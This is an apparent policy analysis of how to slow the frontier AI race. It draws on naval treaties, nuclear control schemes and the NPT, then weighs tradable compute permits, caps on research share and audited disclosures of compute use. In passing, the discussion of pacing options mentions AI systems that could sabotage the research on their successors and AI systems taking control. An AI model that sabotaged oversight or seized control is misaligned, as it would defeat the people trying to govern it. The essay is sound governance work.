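The naval treaties clearly slowed the race to build battleships. Governments scrapped the ships on the list, cut naval budgets and, with a few agreed exceptions, started no new battleships for about fifteen years. The U.S. Naval Institute article reports that historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced military spending and improved relations for a time. Krepon calls the ten-year building holiday "a fiction" because construction moved to cruisers and submarines. That seems too strong, since the largest cruiser was less than a third the size of the largest battleship.

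The effect of the later quotas is harder to judge, because some countries would have built little anyway. In the mid-1920s Congress authorized eight large cruisers but paid for only two. Even in 1936, Krepon notes, American plans would not have brought the fleet up to its treaty strength until 1942. By the 1930s the limits therefore restrained Japan, which built close to them, more than they restrained the United States, which was building less than they allowed.

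In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted a "common upper limit", which would give the three largest naval powers equal fleets. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied for the American government that countries were entitled to equal security, but that this did not require equal armaments when their defensive needs differed. Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker agreement. Naval Gazing (2019) describes its "escalator clauses", which released the signatories from its limits if a country outside the agreement exceeded them, so one state's departure loosened the others' quotas.

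Politics inside Japan mattered as much as the ratio. Naval officers who opposed the treaties drove their supporters out of positions of influence, and Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had forced through the 1930 agreement, was shot soon afterwards and later died. Governments had also come to believe that spending on warships could revive a depressed economy. But the ratio made compromise harder, because it had become a measure of national rank. Dividing compute between the United States and China according to what each has now would carry the same risk, since the country with the smaller share would have more reason to reject the division as its power grew.

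### Could an authority above states own the material?

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, American officials considered ending national control of the material used to make them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, for which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the reasoning, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could operate less dangerous facilities under licence.

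The report rejected a simpler plan in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. Under that plan, a country could lawfully mine uranium and enrich it for power stations, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do next. If only the Authority could enrich uranium, finding any national enrichment plant would prove a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

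Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and to foreign control of its industry by a body in which America's friends would have a majority. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

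The United States and the Soviet Union may have had no way to agree on the order of the steps. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its advantage before it knew whether the controls worked. The Soviet Union would give up its chance of catching up if it opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in August 1949. Proposals to replace competing labs with a single joint developer of frontier AI face a similar problem whenever one country is ahead.

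### Public owners, private users

The United States could not arrange for a single public body to own fissile material internationally, but it did so at home. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the sole owner of fissile material in the country and of almost all the plants that produced it. From 1954 companies could own reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964 and phased it in over the following years. The government kept control of the material after giving up ownership, because owners still needed a licence and had to account for their material and admit inspectors.

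Federal ownership kept American companies from competing to build bombs, but it did not slow the government, whose stockpile grew from about nine weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. American law also could not stop other countries. The 1946 act cut off most nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. Similarly, a government that took over all the frontier labs within its borders would end the contest among them but would keep its own reasons to race against other states.

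Western Europe separated ownership from use more sharply. Under the Euratom treaty, in force since 1958, enriched uranium and plutonium belong to the Community. The companies and states that lawfully possess them have an unlimited right to use and consume them. A supply agency has an option to buy material produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, users usually negotiate their own contracts and the agency approves them. European Commission inspectors check the accounts.

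These rules do not cover material for defence, and France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, two years after joining Euratom. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, Euratom gave the Community ownership but left the right of withdrawal with the users. A public body could own every advanced chip and lease the chips to labs on similar terms, but this would hardly affect the race unless the lease also restricted how labs used them.

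### Restraint in return for technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allocates permission to have nuclear weapons. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may have them, and all other members promise not to. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for this and no quota on their weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the other members' civilian nuclear material.

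*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) explains why so many countries accepted such an unequal arrangement. Washington and Moscow at first discussed only a ban on spreading weapons. Countries without weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers therefore added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Members agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

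Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar exchange could work in AI. In their model, two states can do research in each period. Research can cause accidents that harm both, and any discovery may produce transformative AI, which brings lasting benefits to the state that develops it first and lasting harm to the other. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, sharing ends and they go back to competing.

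In one example, doing research costs 1 per period, winning the race brings 1 per period afterwards, and losing costs 4. The gap is how many discoveries ahead the leader is.

| Gap | State behind | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, since it might overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to race, since it is likely to win anyway | Race |

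They call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. If the penalty for losing is only 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader doesn't fear a race enough to make concessions to avoid it. The middle range also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If these are worth little, a state far enough behind will stop even if the leader shares nothing.

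Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal. If the leader instead paid its rival to stop, the gap would widen with every discovery until the rival could no longer threaten to catch up and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A rival that foresaw this would reject the deal or start racing before the payments ended. A single large payment would not help either, because the rival could take the money and race anyway. In some versions of the model, the technology-sharing deal holds even when the leader cannot see whether its rival is doing secret research, provided that the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious damage.

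Under the bargain, one state does research instead of two, which halves the expected number of accidents in each period, but the leader continues at the same speed. The model does not include a choice between working quickly and working carefully, so it cannot show whether a leader without competition would take more care. It also treats each state as a single actor, whereas the leading country in AI contains several labs that would still be racing one another.

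### How well did the nuclear bargain work?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine countries have them, although about 40 have the ability to build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation, because many countries that gave up the option also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and those least interested in nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign.

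The evidence on the technology side of the bargain is mixed. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Another found that the prospect of help persuaded some countries to join, especially after India's nuclear test in 1974 led suppliers to make membership a condition of help. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States was not committed to helping members and did help some countries outside it. But a promise of help can attract members even if the country making it does not intend to be generous.

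Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while the treaty's inspectors, from the IAEA, were checking the sites it had declared. The agency discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. A new type of agreement in 1997 gave inspectors wider access, though each country chooses whether to accept it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

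The naval and nuclear arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Unit | Holder of the right | How others could check | What escaped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | Tons of warship | Individual states | Notices of new ships | Exempt ship types, false tonnages | 1923 to 1936 |
| Baruch Plan | Mines, plants and weapon material | An international authority | The authority would run the plants and inspect for others | Soviet programme, which was already under way | Never began |
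| US federal ownership | Fissile material | The federal government | Licences, accounts and inspections | Weapons programmes abroad | 1946 to 1964 |
| Euratom | Civilian fissile material | The Community, with rights of use for holders | Accounts and inspections | Military material | Since 1958 |
| NPT | Permission to have nuclear weapons | Five states | IAEA inspections of civilian material | Non-members, secret plants, withdrawal | Since 1970 |

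### Are chips like uranium?

In some ways AI chips would be easier to control than nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each nuclear good subject to international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, building on current export controls, under which countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would play the role that access to reactor technology plays in the NPT.

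Inspectors can tell roughly what uranium is suitable for by measuring how much of it is the isotope used in bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, while power stations typically need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent. The distinction is imperfect, because uranium enriched for a power station has already had more than half of the work needed to make it suitable for a bomb. Still, chips have no equivalent property to measure, since the same chip can answer customers' questions and train a stronger model on the same day.

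The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, so the IAEA can use a fixed figure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a country might make one. But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer two years from now would need only 100 chips to do what takes 900 today. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could train a model across many scattered sites.

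Theft of a finished AI model would also be harder to detect than theft of nuclear material. In 1965 American officials found that a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never settled whether it had been stolen or lost in pipes and waste, but the accounts at least showed that it was missing. An inventory would show no loss if a thief copied a model's weights.

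AI may also leave less time to respond when an agreement ends. Japan's two-year notice gave the other naval powers time to plan new ships, and a battleship took several years to build. The NPT requires only three months' notice, but a country without fissile material would usually need much longer to make a weapon. In Gan's model, the takeoff period lasts only 18 months when labs race at full speed. If a state gave two years' notice that it was leaving a compute agreement and stopped complying at once, it could finish that race before the notice expired. A state that had kept its chips and staff together would need no time to rebuild.

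## How would tradable permits for AI compute work?

A compute permit would let its holder use or install a stated amount of compute, and holders could trade permits within a fixed total. The permits would work more like sulphur allowances than like the naval treaties, which fixed each country's tonnage and banned its sale. Three proposals from 2026 each put the limit at a different point between the chip factory and the customer.

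Christoph would limit the most dangerous training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, judging by their compute and other signs of capability, and would cap their total compute over a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute in those runs. They would need more permits per unit of compute if independent evaluators found their safeguards weak, and fewer if the safeguards were strong.

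Plan A, the main path in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. Countries cap how many robots and how much compute they produce, auction permits to build them, and let companies resell the permits. Most of the money goes to citizens as a dividend. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) treat the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies pay before they build.

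*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting inference, the running of finished models to answer users. The proposal is meant to save electricity and help universities and small companies compete, not to slow the race.

| | Christoph | Plan A | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a permit | Compute in high-stakes training runs | Building new compute and robots | Power used to serve customers |
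| How companies get permits | Auction | Auction | Free, in proportion to their own use |
| How enforcement works | Random audits, with penalties that rise for repeat offenders | Close monitoring of special industrial zones | Heavy fines and taxes |
| What needs no permit | Smaller training runs and inference | Consumer chips and better algorithms | Training and research |

### Choosing the unit and the total

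A permit could count chips, electricity or calculations. Counting chips would encourage companies to pack more performance into each one, as navies did with each ton of warship. Plan A avoids this by counting H100-equivalents, which *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines as compute converted into the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A new chip with twice that performance would need two permits. Bornstein and Bedi count megawatts, which suits their purpose because a company with more efficient chips can do more with each permit. But this would weaken a scheme meant to slow the race, since every new generation of chips would loosen the limit.

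In Plan A, the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The agreement lets production grow fourfold each year. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox instead describe a limit of one doubling a year. They may mean the growth of the whole economy, which they put at about 85 percent a year by 2032–33.

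Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. Gan's model assumes that labs' compute grows at this rate without a cap, and Growiec and colleagues report a similar rate for the compute behind today's frontier models. If the present trend continued, Plan A's hardware cap would therefore hardly slow anyone. The cap matters in the scenario because AI-run factories could otherwise multiply chips and robots much faster. The delay to superintelligence depends more on a separate rule against rapid progress through automated AI research, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

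The size of the dividend indicates how scarce the permits would have to be. According to an article from the investment platform Webull, the plan would pay each American adult $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. With about 270 million adults, the 2032 payment would cost roughly $12 trillion. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, enough to cover the 2032 payment. But a government that had promised such payments might choose the cap that raised the most money instead of the safest one.

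### Two labs and eight permits

An invented example shows what trade adds to a cap. Labs A and B both use compute for capability research. When A uses *a* units and B uses *b*, another unit is worth 8 − *a* to A and 4 − *b* to B, after the cost of chips and electricity. Without a cap, each lab expands until another unit is worth nothing to it, so A uses 8 units and B uses 4.

Now suppose the government issues eight permits and gives each lab four. Another unit would be worth 4 to A, while B's last unit is worth almost nothing to it. A therefore buys permits from B until the next unit is worth the same to both. At that point A has six permits, B has two and the price is 2 per permit. The two extra units are worth 6 to A, which pays 4 for them. B gives up research worth 2 and receives 4. Each lab gains 2, and total use stays at 8.

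Christoph's risk weights change how many permits a lab needs for each unit. The table adds two cases, with evaluators finding A's safeguards weak in one and strong in the other.

| Arrangement | A's use | B's use | Total use | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 8 | 4 | 12 | None |
| Eight permits, no trade | 4 | 4 | 8 | None |
| Eight permits, with trade | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| With trade, and A needs 1.5 permits per unit | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
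| With trade, and A needs 0.5 permits per unit | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The cap slows the two labs as a group, and trading determines how much of the research each one does. Here trading favours the leader, A, which did twice as much research as B before the cap and does three times as much after trading. If the agency had given all eight permits to B, A would still have ended up with six and B with two, but A would have paid much more.

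Whether this matters for safety depends on how the danger arises. In Gan's model every lab's research adds danger, so society would care mainly about the total, which trade doesn't change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leading lab uses up the safety margin. Without trade, the cap cuts A's research from 8 to 4. Trade raises it back to 6, undoing half of the benefit. A regulator who accepted Fudenberg and Koh's model would want to limit how many permits one lab may hold.

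Such a limit would also guard against a lab buying permits to weaken its rival. Suppose each permit moving from B to A raises A's expected profit by a further 3, because A becomes more likely to dominate the market, and lowers B's by a further 1. A's gain can exceed B's loss because one dominant company often earns more than two competing companies combined. A would then buy three permits instead of two, at a price of 4, and end up with seven times as much research as B. The sale would benefit both labs but might harm customers.

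### What a risk weight does to the cap

When A needs 1.5 permits per unit, its research falls from 6 units to 4.3. A's extra demand for permits pushes up their price, so B's research falls too, even though nobody has criticised B's safeguards. The eight permits now cover fewer than six units of research.

A discount has the opposite effect. If A needs only half a permit per unit, four permits cover all the research it wants, and the other four are enough for B. The permits become worthless, and total use returns to 12, its level without a cap. That would be a good outcome only if A's safeguards halved the danger of each unit and B's research were safe enough to need no restraint. The agency could prevent the increase by issuing fewer permits whenever it granted discounts.

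The scheme then depends on the evaluations. Christoph compares the weights to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and accepts that banks try to game those rules. A mistaken weight for AI would affect both a lab's costs and how much research the whole industry could do.

### A market with no cap

Markets for compute already exist, and the American government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends developing spot and forward markets like those for commodities. A university could rent chips for immediate use in a spot market, or agree today on the price of renting them next year in a forward market.

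These markets help people find compute and plan their spending, but they do not limit how much compute is used. If labs want more, the price rises and suppliers build more data centres until it falls again. In a capped market, the price of a permit would rise but the total amount of compute allowed would stay the same. A government that auctioned permits would also collect part of what labs now pay chip makers and cloud companies when compute is scarce. An exchange for compute would be useful to a permit scheme because the two could share brokers and contracts. However, setting up an exchange would not be a first step towards slowing the race.

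### Would a limit on inference slow anyone down?

Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that a limit on all computation would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The exemption is large, since they estimate that training one leading model will soon take about as many calculations as OpenAI needs to answer its users for a year, around 10²⁷. It could be larger still, because the lab whose accounts Gan examined spent most of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers.

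Their scheme also has no fixed total of allowances. A company's allowances equal the number of calculations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for the power each calculation should take and by an adjustment that is normally 1. If a company performs 100 calculations and the benchmark is one unit of power for each, it receives 100 allowances. If its chips need only 0.8 units per calculation, it can sell the 20 spare allowances or use them to perform 25 more calculations. If it performs more calculations, its allocation for the next year will be based on the higher number. The rule rewards efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but allows the industry to keep growing.

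The proposal includes a proof that companies would perform fewer calculations under tradable permits. In the model, each extra calculation improves performance by less than the one before, and a company stops when the improvement no longer covers the cost. Paying for a permit, or giving up the chance to sell it, raises that cost. In one numerical example, the permit price doubles the cost of a calculation, and compute use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. But the proof assumes that each company's free allocation of permits is fixed. Under the proposed allocation rule, a company that performs more calculations this year can expect more free permits later, which offsets much of the permit price and weakens the incentive to cut back.

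A stricter limit on inference could make the capability race worse, at least at first. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If a new rule allows only 45 for customers, the lab would probably move the other 15 to research, raising its research compute from 40 to 55.

Losing customers might later reduce what the lab can spend on chips. If it had to shrink from 100 units to 80, it would have 35 left for research, fewer than before the rule. Serving customers would also be less profitable, which would make leading the market less valuable. These effects would be weaker for a lab whose investors were willing to fund research years before it earned anything.

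The proposal covers only inference for consumers, so a lab could run unlimited copies of a model to help its own researchers. That would encourage it to keep its best systems internal, where rivals could not see them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Limiting only consumer inference would leave most of the capability race unaffected and could intensify it for a while.

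Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on each sale of a model's output. It is meant to protect government revenue as AI replaces taxed workers, and it would have the same gap. It would apply where the customer is, so a company could not escape it by moving its data centres abroad. Bornstein and Bedi give allowances away partly to keep companies from moving, so the tax might be the simpler way to discourage wasteful use.

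### Should the government fix the price instead?

A government could also charge a fee for research compute and let labs use as much as they are willing to pay for. In the two-lab example, a fee of 2 per unit has the same result as eight tradable permits, with A using six units and B using two. The choice between a fee and a cap matters when the government is wrong about how much labs value compute.

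Suppose a breakthrough makes every unit worth 3 more to both labs. With eight permits, total use stays at 8 and the permit price rises from 2 to 5, whereas a fee of 2 would let total use increase to 14.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when a mistaken fee does more damage than a mistaken cap. If each unit of research does harm worth 2, however many units there are, the fee is better, because the cap prevents six units that are worth more to the labs than the harm they do, a loss of 9. If research does no harm up to 10 units but harm worth 100 beyond that, the cap is better, because it prevents research worth 21 to the labs but avoids the loss of 100 that the fee would allow.

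When the curves are straight lines, Weitzman's rule gives the advantage of a fee over a cap as *s*²(*c* − *h*)/2*c*². Here *s* is the typical size of the government's error about the value of compute, *c* is how quickly each further cut becomes more costly for labs, and *h* is how quickly the harm from each additional unit grows. In the example with constant harm, *s* is 3, *c* is 0.5 and *h* is 0, which gives 9 again. When *h* is larger than *c*, the result is negative and the cap is better.

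A danger threshold like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a cap a clear advantage only if regulators have some idea of where the threshold is. Such a threshold is an extreme case of fast-growing harm, but nobody knows where it lies. Suppose crossing it does harm worth 40, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 6 and 14 units. Each unit in that range then adds a one-in-eight chance of crossing, or an expected harm of 5. The expected harm per unit is therefore constant across the range, as in the case where the fee was right.

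The race is a better argument for a cap. Weitzman's reasoning treats what companies will pay for a unit as its value to society. In a race, much of what a lab will pay reflects the chance to take customers from a rival, which transfers profit without creating any. If two labs drew level and became desperate to overtake each other, a fee would let both speed up even though speed had become no more useful, whereas a cap would still limit the total compute in use.

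Some carbon markets combine the two methods by setting a minimum and a maximum permit price. A minimum auction price would help in AI because it would keep permits from becoming worthless if officials issued too many. A maximum price would loosen the cap when the race was most intense, because officials would release more permits once labs had bid the price up to the maximum.

### Does expensive compute make labs more careful?

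Permits raise the cost of compute, and labs use compute for safety research as well as capability. In an early model of this problem, a higher price can either raise or lower the chance of disaster (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*).

Each lab in the model buys compute at a set price and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance improves its chance of winning a prize. The parameter α measures how well safety improves with more safety compute, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. When the labs are identical, a higher compute price makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

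For example, suppose a lab doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. Let α and β both be 0.5, so that the dividing line for θ is 1, and let the lab's odds of avoiding a disaster start at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If θ is 1.5, doubling lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, because the added danger from a more powerful system outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work. In that case, expensive compute protects people. If θ is 0.5, doubling raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent, so expensive compute does harm.

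Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically on many cases but did not prove them. Their result is mainly a warning about charging for all compute regardless of its use. A permit needed only for capability research would leave the price of safety research unchanged, giving labs a reason to shift chips towards safety. But inspectors would have to distinguish the two kinds of research.

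Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens when one lab pays less than its rival, as a lab with a low risk weight would. A very large discount makes a disaster unlikely, because the favoured lab is so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A moderate discount can backfire if the favoured lab is only somewhat more concerned about safety, because the rival may skimp on safety to keep up and add more danger than the favoured lab removes.

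Christoph's discount rewards safeguards that evaluators have checked, so the rival could earn it too. This is an advantage over the discounts in the model, which a lab receives regardless of what it does with the compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts with conditions of this kind, but their model does not include them.

### Cheating and saving up

Christoph proposes random audits instead of constant supervision. If a permit costs 2 and auditors catch one violation in five, the fine must exceed 10 per missing permit to make obeying cheaper. The fine would have to be larger in a close race, because the unlicensed research might also win the lab the market. Labs could also try to avoid the rules legally by splitting one large training run into several, each below the threshold.

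A fine would not work between states. Under Plan A, 80,000 Hours reports, kill switches controlled by the rival country would destroy the compute built since the agreement began if the agreement broke down. A country therefore could not sign, build up its hardware and then leave to race with it, though its researchers would keep what they had learned.

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years. This is harmless for electricity use and gives companies a reason to use less early on, but it could be dangerous in a race. A lab that saved a quarter of its permits in each of two years could run at one and a half times its normal limit in the third. Labs would want to use their saved permits in the last few months before the most capable systems arrive, which is when most of the danger occurs in Gan's model. Permits that expired after a few months would prevent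 this.

### Better algorithms loosen the cap

A compute cap limits how many calculations labs perform, but the danger depends on what those calculations achieve, so the cap would weaken as labs learned to do more with the same compute. According to a September 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the cost of reaching a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins may explain part of that fall, so it may overstate how quickly a cap would weaken.

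If algorithms alone became three times as efficient each year, the government would have to withdraw two thirds of the remaining permits every year to keep the cap equally strict. The European Union, even after its reforms, cuts its carbon cap by less than 5 percent a year. Labs that had built data centres expecting to use them would resist much faster cuts. Officials would also depend on the labs to learn how quickly algorithms were improving, and a lab that expected to lose permits would have an incentive to hide a discovery.

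A cap can speed up algorithmic progress by giving researchers more reason to find efficient methods. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip sales had this effect in China, where DeepSeek built models that performed about as well as the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. They regard this as a success for efficiency, but it would undermine a cap meant to slow capability gains. A cap could also slow algorithmic progress if it covered experiments, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. No one knows which effect would be stronger under a tight cap.

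Plan A aims to make algorithms less important. Companies would have to publish their research, which would reduce the reward for finding a better method first. Regulators would also steer developers towards progress mainly through larger training runs, which inspectors can count. These measures would not help if someone found a method efficient enough to run on ordinary computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan leaves consumer chips alone unless production seems likely to roughly double. Governments might then require permits for those chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so they cannot train AI. That threshold assumes dangerous training will keep needing a very large number of consumer chips, but better algorithms would lower the number.

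## Could a rule limit how labs use the compute they already own?

A government could let labs keep all their chips but restrict how they use them, much as a zoning law can stop people from building a factory on land they own. Under a research-share cap, a lab may use only a set fraction of its own compute for capability research. The rest has to go to customers, safety research or other uses, and the lab cannot sell its allowance or buy a rival's.

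### The options of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, set out four tentative options.

The simplest such rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring labs to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

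Another option sets two minimum shares, for example 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. Auditors would check that the lab had published the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether each project really was safety research. A lab that used this share to strengthen its models would be giving the method to its rivals by publishing it. Regulators would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast.

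Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could limit which models labs may use to automate AI research. Labs might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it this way. Each model would then start speeding up work on the next one later, and labs would have more time before they relied on systems that could sabotage that work.

The last option is to cap risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that risk to stay below 1 percent a month. A lab could meet the limit in any way it chose, such as by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if regulators ran it well, but the assessments would be subjective and so easier for a government to misuse. The limit would also need to be set carefully. If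 it applied to each of three labs separately, and all three stayed just under it for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would wait for evidence before limiting how labs use their compute. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, then shift a lab's resources to serving customers or to safety work only after the lab crossed a threshold. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a rule should not put cautious labs at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies.

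### A cap of about 15 percent

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a single cap on compute for capability research. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrates the cap with a lab's accounts before and after a cut.

| Use of compute | Before (percent) | After (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
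| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Safety and other research that adds little capability | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows together fall from 66 to 20 percent. Larsen and Dean's main estimate assumes a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this cap would cause a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

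They reason that slowing AI progress means either reducing an input, such as compute for experiments and training, or making labs use their inputs less efficiently. But even a large cut in research compute might gain only about a year. Cutting research from 66 to 15 percent of a lab's total compute removes more than three quarters of its research compute. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the lab's research compute will return to its original amount in about 13 months.

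The delay in capability would be somewhat shorter than 13 months, because the lab keeps what it learned before the cap. For the same cut, Gan's formula for research speed gives a delay of about nine months, assuming an 18-month takeoff period. However, *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, which models a larger cut, notes that treating AI progress as one continuous training run probably understates the delay, because labs sometimes have to start a training run from scratch, which takes longer with less compute.

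Capping research at a fixed share of compute reduces it once, but research compute still grows as total compute does. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete, so the delay keeps growing. To hold research compute constant while total compute doubled every six months, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15 to 7.5 percent after six months and to 3.75 percent after a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends the more direct approach of a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research.

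A cap is stronger if it covers experiments as well as large training runs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a government delayed only the large runs, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and labs could apply the accumulated improvements all at once when training resumed. Lifland calls this a software overhang.

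Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control. They want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable, such as the international agreement in Plan A. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

### What would an auditor check?

The proposal depends on verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, independently audited reports of how a company uses its compute. Lifland argues that almost every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs them. Even a rule that required safeguards would have to restrict labs that had not yet installed them, and an auditor could not confirm that those labs were complying without knowing how they used all their compute.

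Dean and Larsen (2026) describe on their proposal's website how companies would account for their compute use. A company would log every job run on its chips, including the type of chip, the number of hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. When somebody used a finished model, the company would record which model they used, how much text it processed and whether the results were used for training. Companies would also keep transcripts, except where they had agreed not to retain a customer's data. If an AI agent started a research job, the records would link the job to the agent.

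Next, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It would estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate capability work from everything else. Capability work would include training stronger models, testing better algorithms, preparing training data, and any internal use of AI to help with these.

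The company would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe around 30 of the projects it had classed as adding little capability, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Readers could use these descriptions to judge whether the classification was reasonable.

The main worry is that labs would misreport how they use their compute. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under strong pressure to get around it. They claim extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a lab that reported using 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research compute than the rule allows. By the earlier arithmetic, this would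 shorten the delay by up to three months.

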